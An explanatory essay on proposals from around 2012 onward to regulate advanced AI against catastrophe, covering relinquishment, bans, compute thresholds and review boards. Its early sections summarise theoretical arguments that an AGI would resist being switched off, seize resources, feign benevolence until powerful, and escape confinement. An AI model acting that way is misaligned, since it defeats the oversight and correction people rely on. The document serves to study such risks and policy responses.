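# How People Around 2012 Proposed to Regulate AI to Prevent Catastrophe

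## What people feared from AI around 2012, and who was discussing rules

Between about 2000 and 2015, a small group of lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists asked whether law could lower the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would cause a global catastrophe. The discussion was most active around 2012. People proposed bans, review boards, treaties, surveillance, public funding for safer AI, and AI systems that would police other AI systems. They also argued over whether a government could enforce any of these measures. The fullest guide to the debate is *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2013), a survey by Kaj Sotala and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which they later revised for a journal.

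### The argument for worrying

The AI that people used in 2012 was narrow, meaning that each program was built for one domain, such as chess or share trading. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant AI that would perform at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks, including new ones. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), the journal version of the survey, reported that many writers expected AGI within twenty to one hundred years. It called a risk catastrophic if it might do serious harm on a global scale and kill ten million people or more, and existential if it threatened human extinction.

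AGI might gain power gradually. Companies and governments would hand over one job after another because machines did the work better or more cheaply, until machines made most decisions and nobody could easily take them back. It might also happen suddenly, through what the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 called an intelligence explosion. A machine clever enough to improve its own design would become better at improving it, and so on until humans were far behind. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) set out the case in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the Singularity Institute, a small American research organization devoted to this risk. They conceded that although each advance helps AI to find the next one, the easy improvements run out. They still thought AI would probably improve quickly.

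Writers at the time called this rise a "takeoff". In a soft takeoff, AGI becomes far more powerful than humans slowly enough for people to correct mistakes. In a hard takeoff, as Sotala and Yampolskiy defined it, AGI gains effective control of the world within a few years or less (earlier writers had said months). Spare hardware could make a hard takeoff possible. Estimates of the human brain's capacity ranged from 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second, and the fastest supercomputer of November 2012 managed about 10^16, although the units do not convert exactly. If only the software was missing, whoever developed it might be able to run thousands of copies at once. A slow start would not rule out a hard takeoff, because research could speed up sharply as the last human tasks were automated. Automating half of AI research at most doubles its speed, because humans still have to do the other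 half, while automating 99 percent could speed it up about a hundredfold.

People feared that an AGI could cause a catastrophe without being malicious. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, had argued that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and that a system can't pursue its goal after someone switches it off. An AGI with no interest in human welfare would therefore tend to gather resources that people need and to protect itself from interference. Yudkowsky and colleagues added that such a system might act benevolent until it was powerful enough that it no longer needed to. Giving an AGI good values also looked hard. For example, a machine told to satisfy human preferences could alter people's brains so that they wanted things that were easy to supply. These arguments were theoretical, and no AGI existed in 2012 to test them on.

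Sotala and Yampolskiy said people often forgot that nearly all AGIs must be safe, not just some, or something must stop the unsafe ones from doing great harm. Even if a careful laboratory completely solves the technical problem of making its own AGI safe, a careless one can still build a dangerous AGI. Any plan therefore has to work on developers who would rather ignore it, and law is the obvious candidate for doing that.

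### Who took part

The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took the risk seriously but mostly did not pursue regulation. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had called for global restrictions on dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky and colleagues replied that the benefits and competitive advantages of AI would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. They preferred to work on "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose benevolent motives would survive its own self-improvement. Their list of useful projects also included research on international cooperation and on avoiding an arms race, well below Friendly AI.

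Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford did much of the philosophical work, including research on existential risk and on keeping an AGI confined. Cambridge gained its own center for the study of existential risk in 2012. Some participants were trying to build AGI themselves, the best known being Ben Goertzel. He and Joel Pitt argued for open-source development instead of regulation.

The lawyers disagreed about what governments should do. Richard Posner, a US federal judge, wanted a federal board that could forbid dangerous research projects. Grant Wilson outlined an international treaty. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, thought the government should leave AGI development unregulated and fund research into safe AGI.

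### The skeptics

Most AI researchers did not share the worry. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's scientific society, convened a panel of leading researchers on AI's long-term future and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI asked the panel to consider both guidelines for research and policies that might constrain autonomous systems. The panel met at the end of February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the panel's interim report, contrasts the biologists, who met during a moratorium on fast-moving research, with AI scientists, who openly called their own field's progress somewhat disappointing.

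The panel was skeptical overall of an intelligence explosion and of large-scale loss of control. The group that examined these fears suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were, but its members agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex systems would be valuable. Some also wanted a sharper definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study how likely one was. Another group discussed who should be liable when an autonomous system causes costly harm that nobody foresaw. Although the panel's charge mentioned policy, the interim report proposes no rules.

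Sotala and Yampolskiy took the panel as evidence of mainstream academic opinion and concluded that governments were unlikely to regulate AGI soon. Selman recalled in a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that in 2009 the panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings, which came from outside AI, too alarmist. But five years on, Selman wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had started to work. Horvitz (2014), *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traces a much longer inquiry into the same questions back to the panel.

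Other critics had different reasons for doing nothing. Gordon Moore, known for Moore's law on the growth of computing power, and the psychologist Steven Pinker thought AGI was remote. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann held that ethical concern is a scarce resource that people should not devote to unlikely futures. Posner, although he discussed a federal board, thought dedicated work on AGI could wait while people gathered information.

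Sotala and Yampolskiy answered with a comparison to asteroids. Even on a high estimate of one civilization-threatening impact per hundred thousand years, the chance in any century is about 0.1 percent, yet people generally accept that asteroid defense is worth studying. The chance of AGI within a century seemed considerably higher. They also pointed out that experts had a poor record of predicting AGI, which undercut confidence that it was far off as much as confidence that it was near. Their argument seems right, but it supports research more than law, because a ban or a licensing system would restrict many people, unlike watching for asteroids.

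A different group expected AGI but saw little danger in it. Blay Whitby, who wrote on AI and ethics, argued that AGIs would have no particular motive to act against humans, and that the most intelligent people had never consistently held the most authority. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, saw no good examples of algorithms that could be improved indefinitely. The physicist David Deutsch argued that human minds are already universal reasoners, so computers could at best speed up the testing of theories. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied to Whitby with Omohundro's argument about resources. They replied to McDermott and Deutsch that an AGI could be dangerous without being a superior kind of mind, because it could copy itself, coordinate with its copies, or think faster. McDermott's objection is relevant to an intelligence explosion, but not to the possibility that an AGI gains power gradually.

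Some people also thought it was too early to do anything useful. In their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy responded with a point from Eliezer Yudkowsky: research might show that whole classes of AGI design are unsafe, and it would be better to learn that before companies had invested heavily in them. A few writers went further than any of the skeptics and said that human extinction would not matter if more intelligent or better-behaved machines took over. Sotala and Yampolskiy answered that intelligence is not the same as value, and that much about present-day humans is worth preserving.

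### AI law in 2012

Some laws on AI did exist for narrow systems in particular uses, beginning with driverless cars. Nevada's governor signed the Nevada Legislature's *AB511* (2011) on June 16, 2011, and its main sections took effect on March 1, 2012. The text that Blackman (2012) quoted in *Nevada’s Autonomous Car Law* directed the state's motor vehicle department to set minimum safety standards, provide for testing and restrict tests to specified areas. *NRS 482A.020* of the Nevada Revised Statutes (2011) defined artificial intelligence as the use of computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings", which is broad enough to cover an animatronic doll. That breadth did little harm in a chapter about cars, but a law on AGI would have depended much more on its definition.

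Florida's governor approved the Florida Senate's *CS/HB 1207* (2012) on April 13, 2012, after both chambers had passed it without a single vote against. California followed on September 25, according to the California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2012). Its statute, the California Legislature's *SB 1298* (2012), was the most detailed of the three. A company could test a car on public roads only with a driver in the seat, ready to take over, and with $5 million of insurance or an equivalent guarantee. Before general use, the manufacturer had to apply to the state and certify, among other things, that:

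- the operator could easily switch the system off;
- the car would warn the operator of a failure, and could come to a complete stop if the operator did not respond;
- a separate recorder would store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before any collision.

For cars that could run with nobody inside, the department could add further conditions, and its approval would take effect no sooner than 180 days after the application. So in 2012 California had rules requiring prior approval, human override and accident records for AI. The rules applied to vehicles on public roads and did not cover the research behind them.

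People also called for rules on high-frequency trading, in which algorithms buy and sell within fractions of a second. Rapid automated trading had contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in US share prices. Sotala and Yampolskiy cited a Reuters story from September 2012 about a German cabinet plan to tighten rules on high-frequency trading.

The third area was weapons. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), a directive issued on November 21, required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it did not define the appropriate level. Certain systems could go through the ordinary approval process, such as human-supervised defenses of a base against incoming attacks, provided they did not select people as targets. Other systems needed approval from two under secretaries and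 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary could waive most of this review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review. The directive did not apply to autonomous systems for cyberspace operations.

According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), the United States was the first country to announce a policy on fully autonomous weapons, in a 2012 directive. The Department of Defense reissued the directive as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) and kept its wording on human judgment. That wording is now in some tension with targeting doctrine approved in April 2026, which, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, envisions AI initiating actions while humans monitor.

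Sotala and Yampolskiy expected more rules of this kind as AI applications began to affect society, but doubted that these rules would turn into regulation of basic research. The Pentagon's review before development came closest to regulating basic research, but it applied only to the Pentagon.

### The options on the table

MIRI self-published the survey in 2013 because it was too long for a journal, at 60 pages with more than 250 references. *Physica Scripta*, a physics journal, put a version online on December 19, 2014, and included it in its 2015 volume. The survey divided the proposals into those that act on society and those that act on the design of AGI. The design proposals included confining an AGI to a sealed environment, teaching it human values, and building Goertzel's "AI Nanny", a guardian AI that would hold back more powerful ones. The societal proposals fell into five groups.

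| Societal response | What it included | Sotala and Yampolskiy's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | AGI is distant, harmless, or welcome even if it replaces humans | Needs more confidence than the evidence allows |
| Integrate AGI into society | Property law, taxation, fostering good values | Works only with a soft takeoff and AGIs that are already safe |
| Regulate research | Review boards, support for safety research, slowing risky work relative to protective work, international surveillance | Generally in favor; best approach unclear |
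| Enhance humans | Brain implants, copying human minds into computers | Might buy time |
| Relinquish the technology | Outlawing AGI, restricting computer hardware | Not viable |

Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation cautiously. They reasoned that states had brought many technologies under international rules before, and that an AGI arms race was among the worst outcomes imaginable, so even people who doubted regulation would work should support it. They also admitted that effective rules might be infeasible because of AGI's economic and military value and the difficulty of checking compliance, and they left open which regulatory approach would be most effective. Their primary solution was to fund research into safe AGI. This preference is not surprising, since MIRI did such research and Sotala had been a researcher there.

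## Banning or giving up the research

The most direct way to prevent a catastrophe from AGI is not to build it. Writers of the period called this "relinquishment", meaning giving up a line of research because of its dangers. Samuel Butler called for "war to the death" against machines in 1863, but most of the argument around 2012 goes back to an essay that Bill Joy published in 2000.

### Joy's essay and Kurzweil's reply

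*Wired* published Joy's essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", in its April 2000 issue. Markoff (2000) reported it as a break with the technology industry's usual optimism. Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics, in which Joy included machines more intelligent than people. Only large governments could build an atomic bomb, because it needs rare materials and a huge, expensive program, but the new technologies would be within reach of small groups, and some of their products might copy themselves. Joy accepted that the benefits could be enormous, but the atomic scientists had shown that research can gather a momentum of its own before anyone has decided where to stop.

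Joy therefore proposed giving up the most dangerous research, and suggested that scientists take an oath modeled on the doctors' Hippocratic Oath. *Accelerating AI* (McGinnis 2010) described this as computer scientists and engineers swearing off AI research that could lead to machines displacing the human race. People had already proposed at least sixteen oaths for scientists or engineers during the twentieth century. Scientists can take an oath without a law or treaty, but each decides alone what it forbids, and nobody checks whether they keep it.

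Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for optimistic forecasts, partly agreed with Joy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) recalled often defending Joy's predictions against skeptics, and accepted that a responsible policy would include some relinquishment. They disagreed about how much to give up. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted to give up all technology, which Kurzweil thought neither desirable nor feasible. He thought giving up a whole field would fail too. Nanotechnology, for example, came out of a trend toward smaller components across all of industry, so there was no central project to cancel. He argued that a broad ban would also deprive cancer patients of future treatments and push the work underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise.

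Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead, giving up specific dangerous designs while the rest of the field continued. His model was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, which asked researchers not to build physical devices that could replicate themselves in a natural environment. A related rule would forbid replicators that carry their own instructions, so they would have to fetch them from a secure central server that could block the request. Kurzweil also wanted regulators, technical defenses and computer-assisted police surveillance.

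Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that such a mixture could work. People had feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but defenses had kept the damage below a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers. He expected society to defend itself much harder against something that could kill. The comparison is less reassuring for AGI, because virus defenses improved through years of small failures and a hard takeoff might not allow any small failures.

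Fine-grained relinquishment also requires someone to name the dangerous feature. In nanotechnology, self-replication in the wild is an obvious candidate. Kurzweil named no equivalent for AI in his reply to Joy, and according to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he later doubted that partial relinquishment would be enough for AGI.

### Four objections to the oath

McGinnis thought Joy's oath showed that relinquishment could not work. Many scientists would refuse to take it because they did not believe Joy's forecasts. Many governments would not let their scientists honor it, because advances in computing matter too much to national defense. Private industry pays well for advances in AI, so scientists who took the oath would be tempted to break it. Even scientists who wanted to comply would have trouble, because it is hard to predict which discoveries will advance AI in the long run.

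The first objection was accurate for its time, as the skepticism of the AAAI panel in 2009 suggests, but it depends on opinion, which can change. A law could also change what governments and companies reward. The last objection is harder to answer. Engineers developed graphics processors to draw video games, and those chips later became standard hardware for training AI. An engineer who had taken Joy's oath in 2000 would have had no reason to stop working on them.

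Such an oath would also remove careful researchers from the field if only some people kept it, a problem McGinnis did not raise. The people most likely to keep it are the ones who take the danger seriously, so the work would be left to everyone else.

McGinnis was no more hopeful about legal bans. If only the United States gave up AI, hostile states would just have more incentive to develop it. A worldwide ban would meet the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament, and checking compliance would be harder because AI research needs so little equipment. McGinnis doubted that a government could enforce a ban even within its own country, because the research has so many profitable uses.

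### Could anyone draft the ban?

A ban also needs wording that specifies what is prohibited. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) argued that nobody could write it. They had a stake in the question because they were building OpenCog, an open-source AGI system, but their argument can be judged on its merits.

They considered bans before and after an "AGI Sputnik moment", their name for an achievement that would convince the public and policy makers that human-level AGI was coming. They thought that after such a moment, at least some countries would see AGI as too valuable to give up. They expected an earlier ban to be hard to draft, because it could cover only narrow AI and research that might or might not lead to AGI.

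They argue that early AGI technology, like narrow AI, produces useful products, so a government that wanted to stop AGI early would have to restrict things people already depend on. Google and Bing used language processing that was a step toward AGI, but it is hard to imagine the US government forcing everyone back to the AltaVista of 1997. Wall Street firms would not give up AI-based trading while foreign competitors kept it. If the government banned it anyway, it is hard to see who would stop a hedge fund programmer from replacing the approved linear regression, a simple statistical method, with better machine-learning code. A limit on the intelligence of video-game characters would be just as hard to enforce. Hackers would release modifications with smarter characters, and a subculture of pirate games with illegally intelligent opponents might develop.

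Goertzel and Pitt expected readers to object that a ban could spare narrow AI and cover only autonomous systems able to take over the world. They replied that AI researchers had no clear boundary between the two. Goertzel and Pitt believed the difference was real, but they could not turn it into a rigorous test for separating narrow AI from "proto-AGI", meaning systems that represent major partial progress toward the human level. Without such a test, it was unclear how intelligent a call-center chatbot or a house-cleaning robot would have to be before a ban covered it.

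Experts had already tried to devise tests for AGI. A workshop of about a dozen AGI researchers, whose results were published in 2010, reached no definitive conclusion but recommended combining several rigorous evaluations from different scenarios into an overall qualitative judgment. An earlier workshop with US Navy research funding had produced even less. OpenCog was itself hard to classify, because its goal was AGI but its learning modules also worked as narrow AI, and the team had developed some of them largely for that purpose. Goertzel and Pitt concluded that no rule was clear enough to put into law. Banning all AI as a precaution was also out of the question, because narrow AI was valuable, nearly always harmless, and used in almost every part of the economy.

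Nobody would roll back search engines, but a ban on AGI could exempt everything already on the market and forbid only further advances. The trading example is a stronger objection because an inspector would have to read a firm's code to know whether the firm had broken the law. The chatbot question is the hardest because AI improves in small steps, and lawmakers would have to pick the step at which the ban begins.

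A legislature could partly avoid the technical question by banning work done for a particular purpose. Courts already consider what a killer intended when deciding whether a killing was murder, and a statute could make it a crime to pay people to build AGI. Such a law would have covered OpenCog, whose developers openly aimed to build AGI. Leahy and Alfour point out in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have publicly said they are building superintelligence, so the law might also cover them today. Companies could call the same work "better search" or "better coding tools", but hiding their goal would make it harder to recruit and publish. An imperfect ban might therefore slow research more than Goertzel and Pitt assumed.

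### Is a broken ban worse than no ban?

Goertzel and Pitt also argued that an unsuccessful ban could be much riskier than none. If countries systematically violated an international ban, AGI development would shift from cooperative developed countries to "rogue nations". They admitted that this would slow development somewhat, but said it might also make the builders of the first AGI less likely to care about ethics. Kurzweil's warning about pushing research underground is a version of the same argument.

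Whether a broken ban is worse than no ban depends on how much the delay reduces the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if a careful country builds the first AGI and 40 percent if a careless one does, and that without a ban the careless country has a 10 percent chance of being first. The overall risk is then 22 percent. A broken ban that raises the careless country's chance of being first to 50 percent raises the overall risk to 30 percent, which is the kind of increase Goertzel and Pitt feared. But if the delay gives safety researchers time to halve both risks, the overall risk falls to 15 percent. With these numbers, the broken ban is better than no ban if the extra time cuts both risks by more than about 27 percent.

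The argument also assumes that the countries breaking the ban could finish developing advanced AI. That is less obvious now than when people pictured AI research happening in a garage, because the most capable models require enormous amounts of computing power, and a country without the hardware can't simply continue where others stopped.

Goertzel and Pitt have a good point about who would cheat. A government that breaks a safety agreement probably gives safety a low priority, and a secret project can't easily invite outside experts to look for mistakes. Their argument is a good reason not to sign a ban that nobody intends to enforce, but a weaker reason to oppose bans in general, especially if a ban would gain several years.

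### Drawing the line at training compute

Lawmakers have since avoided the problem of defining intelligence by counting the arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. This quantity, called training compute, is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* that outsiders can audit compute with little ambiguity once good accounting rules exist. A developer can also estimate compute before training begins, when there is no model whose intelligence could be tested.

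The main threshold in the EU's AI Act is 10^25 FLOP. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than this has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. No one could have used that much computation in 2012. The fastest supercomputer that November would have needed about eighteen years to perform it. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps determine which models count as general-purpose, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025) explains.

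A company may contest the presumption, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), and the Commission may classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Regulators may also rely on benchmarks and other technical evaluations. This is close to what the AGI workshop recommended in 2010, except that the EU has added a numerical threshold that can settle cases without a dispute over the evaluations.

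American states have set a higher threshold. California's SB 53 covers "frontier models", defined as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025 and, on March 27, 2026, an amended version that closely tracks California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois act closely mirrors the other two. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* says the governor of Illinois signed the act in July. It also says California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's will take effect a year later.

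Under these laws, crossing a threshold brings duties, such as publishing safety plans and reporting serious incidents, rather than a ban. But a ban could use the same kind of threshold, and the example below shows how it would sort hypothetical models. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. About two of the six go into predicting the next token and four into correcting the model afterward.

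| Parameters | Training text | Training compute | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 17 trillion tokens | about 10^23 FLOP | At the general-purpose line | Not a frontier model |
| 100 billion | 15 trillion tokens | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | General-purpose, no presumption of systemic risk | Not a frontier model |
| 200 billion | 15 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Not a frontier model |
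| 1 trillion | 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Frontier model |

Unlike any test of general intelligence so far, the arithmetic is simple enough for a company's lawyers to check. But compute measures effort, which is only loosely related to danger. If researchers find a training method that needs half as many operations, a developer could build a model as capable as the 200-billion-parameter one with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold.

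Such improvements are common. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that GPT-2, one of the company's early language models, may have cost about $43,000 to train, while an equivalent model now costs about $73. Better algorithms account for only part of that drop. Some of it comes from cheaper hardware, which does not change the number of operations but creates a separate problem for regulators, because many more developers can afford to exceed any given limit.

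A company could try to stay under the EU's compute threshold through distillation, which means training a small, efficient model to imitate a large one. Technology's Legal Edge reports that the Commission's guidelines count the compute used for the large model toward the small model's total. The regulator can apply this rule only if it knows which model the developer copied.

Lawmakers knew that their thresholds would become outdated. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when better algorithms or hardware mean they no longer "reflect the state of the art". California's legislature wrote in the statute that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose a catastrophic risk in the future and require more legislation, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025).

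It is less clear whether the thresholds should rise or fall. They should rise as developers use more compute if the aim is to watch the few most advanced models. Thresholds meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger, as a ban's would be, have to fall as training becomes more efficient.

### The calls to prohibit superintelligence

In 2025 and 2026 several groups again called for a ban, this time only on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) rather than on all AI research. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organized a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support.

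Aguirre's Keep the Future Human gives the most exact version. Governments would forbid any AI system that used more than 10^27 FLOP in total, ten times California's threshold, or that ran faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. They could adjust both numbers later, and developers would have to report their compute at much lower levels. The speed limit is about a thousand times the highest estimate of the human brain's capacity that Sotala and Yampolskiy cited. Aguirre accepts that caps this high probably would not prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt society, and relies on strict liability and regulation to address that risk.

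Aguirre also suggests forbidding some kinds of AI whatever their size, including systems that replicate and evolve, that can improve themselves without human help, or that are designed to escape confinement. This is close to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment, but Aguirre lists dangerous AI features, which Kurzweil did not do in 2000.

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour wrote their 2026 proposal for ControlAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk from AI. They want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, which they define as systems powerful enough to outsmart, outdo and outcompete humanity. Under their plan, governments would regulate and monitor its "precursors", such as data centers and today's AI models, but would not ban them outright.

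For that reason Leahy and Alfour oppose a ban on new data centers in the United States. Companies would respond by improving their algorithms, using the data centers they already have, or building in other countries. The United States would weaken itself economically and militarily with no assurance that China would do the same. Leahy and Alfour would, however, support a unilateral ban on superintelligence itself, because they regard an uncontrollable system as a threat to whoever builds it. Countries that broke the international agreement would face export controls, sanctions or trade embargoes. Leahy and Alfour also hold that states have a right to defend themselves against a country that pursues superintelligence.

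These proposals avoid much of the 2012 drafting problem, because search engines, trading programs and game characters would stay legal. But ControlAI's definition depends on what a system could do to humanity, and nobody can safely build the system to find out. A regulator would need to recognize superintelligence in advance, from tests on weaker models or from the amount of compute. Aguirre's caps set a numerical limit on compute, but they would forbid large computations, including some harmless ones, and permit any superintelligence that a developer managed to fit under the limit.

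Enforcement is the other main objection. Aguirre expects resistance over privacy and surveillance, but argues that governments could verify the caps with the cooperation of a handful of large companies, since so few firms make the necessary chips. ControlAI's proposed right of self-defense raises a more serious worry, because a rule that deters violations could also start a war if governments disagree about whether a data center is producing superintelligence or only a precursor.

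A ban also has little political support in Washington. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government has opposed state rules on frontier AI because it worries about overregulation. Those rules mostly require companies to publish and follow safety plans.

Even a ban that governments adopted and enforced would become more burdensome over time. Aguirre concedes that better algorithms may force regulators to lower the limit on compute, or may make compute a poor guide altogether. As hardware gets faster, a fixed limit on speed would also apply to ever smaller groups of chips, and perhaps eventually to a single chip. Regulators would then have to decide what a hedge fund or a game studio may run on its own machines, as Goertzel and Pitt warned in 2012.

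## Review boards, licensing and liability

Several writers wanted to extend to AI the kind of review boards that medical research already had. Board members judge each project individually, so they can work without the general definition of forbidden work that a ban needs.

### How a medical review board works

In the United States, a researcher who wants to experiment on people first sends a written plan to an institutional review board, usually at the researcher's own university or hospital. The plan describes how the researcher will recruit subjects, what will happen to them, what could go wrong and what the study might achieve, and it includes the consent form. Federal rules require the board to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. Members with a conflict of interest can't take part in the decision.

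The board can approve the plan, require changes or reject it, and the university can't overrule a rejection. The board also reviews studies in progress, and can suspend one that breaks the agreed conditions or does unexpected serious harm to its subjects. These powers cover research that federal agencies fund or carry out, as well as trials of drugs and medical devices. Federal law generally doesn't require a company to get a board's permission for a study of people that it funds itself, unless the study tests a drug or medical device.

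The same rules tell a board to weigh the risks to a study's subjects, but not the long-range effects of applying what the study discovers. A board for AGI research would have to weigh mainly those long-range effects, because the danger lies in what the research produces and most of the people at risk are outside the laboratory.

### Sorting narrow AI from possible AGI

In 2012, Yampolskiy and Fox proposed copying these boards for AI in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*. (Yampolskiy also co-wrote the 2013 survey, and Joshua Fox was a research associate of the Singularity Institute.) They considered AGI research unethical unless careful safety design came first, since an AGI could outcompete people for the resources they live on. They also had a concern closer to ordinary medical ethics, that an AGI modeled on the human mind might feel pain, which would make some experiments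 on it wrong for its own sake. Programs that sort mail or check spelling raised neither problem.

Under their plan, a team of AI experts with training in these ethical questions would read each research proposal and decide whether it was narrow AI or might lead to AGI. Narrow projects could go ahead. The board would restrict the others with measures "ranging from supervision, to funding limits, to a partial or complete ban". It would encourage research on making AGI safe, unless the risks of that research outweighed its potential benefits.

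Yampolskiy and Fox do not explain what evidence would show that a project should be banned rather than supervised. They also do not say who would appoint the experts or whether companies would have to obey them.

Yampolskiy and Fox also proposed that, if someone built an AGI and kept it confined, expert reviewers should check each question before anyone put it to the machine. In their example, a scientist has two possible cancer cures, each of which would take about three years to develop, and asks which to try first. A bad answer would waste about three years, but it couldn't introduce a cure that the machine had designed. They admitted that this kind of review guarantees nothing once the AI is cleverer than the reviewers.

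Supporters' main evidence that review boards could work was that medical boards had managed to control how people ran experiments, despite criticism and limited formal powers. That is fair, but medical researchers mostly agree that it is wrong to injure their subjects. Most AI researchers in 2012 did not think they were endangering anyone, so a board with weak powers would have lacked the cooperation it depended on. Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that rules may fail if developers follow only the letter of them and privately think the fears are overblown.

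### Posner's board and the price of extinction

Richard Posner had proposed a stronger measure in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. As Sotala and Yampolskiy describe it, Congress would pass a law requiring a federal catastrophic risks assessment board to review scientific projects in dangerous areas and forbid any that created an undue risk to human survival. Because this would be a legal prohibition rather than a condition of a grant, it could apply to private laboratories too.

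Posner used cost-benefit analysis to decide which risks are undue. *Anti-Prognostication* (Stone 2005), a review of his book, goes through the arithmetic. Economists estimate the value of a life by dividing the payment people demand for accepting a small risk by the size of the risk. If someone wants $7,000 to accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, the value is $7 million, about the average of the estimates Posner used. For extremely unlikely catastrophes he cut the figure to $50,000, arguing that people barely care about tiny risks. He doubled the world population of about six billion as a rough allowance for future generations. Twelve billion lives at $50,000 each come to $600 trillion, his conservative estimate of the cost of human extinction.

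Posner tried this out on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island. Physicists had discussed a remote possibility that its collisions would create a "strangelet", a particle that would convert all the matter it met and shrink the Earth to a sphere about 100 meters across. Posner assumed for the sake of argument that the chance was one in ten million per year. One ten-millionth of $600 trillion is $60 million, so that is the expected annual cost. Over the collider's ten-year life, with future sums discounted at 3 percent a year, the account looks like this:

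| Item | Present value |
|---|---|
| Construction | $0.6 billion |
| Running costs ($130 million a year) | $1.1 billion |
| Risk of extinction ($60 million a year) | $0.5 billion |
| Total cost | $2.2 billion |
| Benefits ($250 million a year) | $2.1 billion |

The collider's benefits exceed its costs by $400 million if the risk of extinction is ignored. Including that risk turns the gain into a $100 million loss, so Posner concluded that the collider should close, at least temporarily.

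This result is easy to reverse, as Parson (2007) pointed out in *The Big One*. Physicists at CERN, the European laboratory, had put the upper limit on the risk at one in 500 million per year. At that risk, the expected cost of extinction drops from $500 million to $10 million, and the collider becomes worth running. But if the benefits are $200 million a year instead of $250 million, the collider was not worth building even if it is perfectly safe. A conventional value of life would make the cost of extinction 40 to 100 times as high.

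Parson found none of Posner's reasons for the $50,000 figure persuasive, and the figure does produce an odd result. For a medium-sized asteroid strike that would kill 1.5 billion people, Posner valued each life at $2 million because such a strike is more likely. By these figures, the strike would cost $3 quadrillion, five times as much as human extinction.

Gary Feldman, a Harvard science professor quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *The End of the World As We Know It?*, thought the strangelet risk was so close to zero that the analysis was no help. Many people thought the risk from AGI was well above zero, but nobody had a way to calculate it. When a risk couldn't be calculated, Posner's fallback was to look for a range of responses that are neither grossly inadequate nor grossly excessive. On that basis, he favored postponing an upgrade of the collider so that physicists could study the danger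 first. Postponement seems a more sensible model for AGI than the table above.

But Posner did not apply any of this to AI. Parson reports that Posner set superintelligent machines aside in the book because he thought they would need decades of scientific advance. Stone, otherwise fairly sympathetic, suspected that Posner had overestimated how hard the software would be to write.

The board was never created. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, found that the US government still managed most catastrophic risks without cost-benefit analysis, and blamed procedure more than any defect in the method. Congress has ordered a federal report on global catastrophic and existential risk, which must forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over ten years and recommend legislation. Such reporting could help a future board, but the requirement does not give anyone the power to stop a project.

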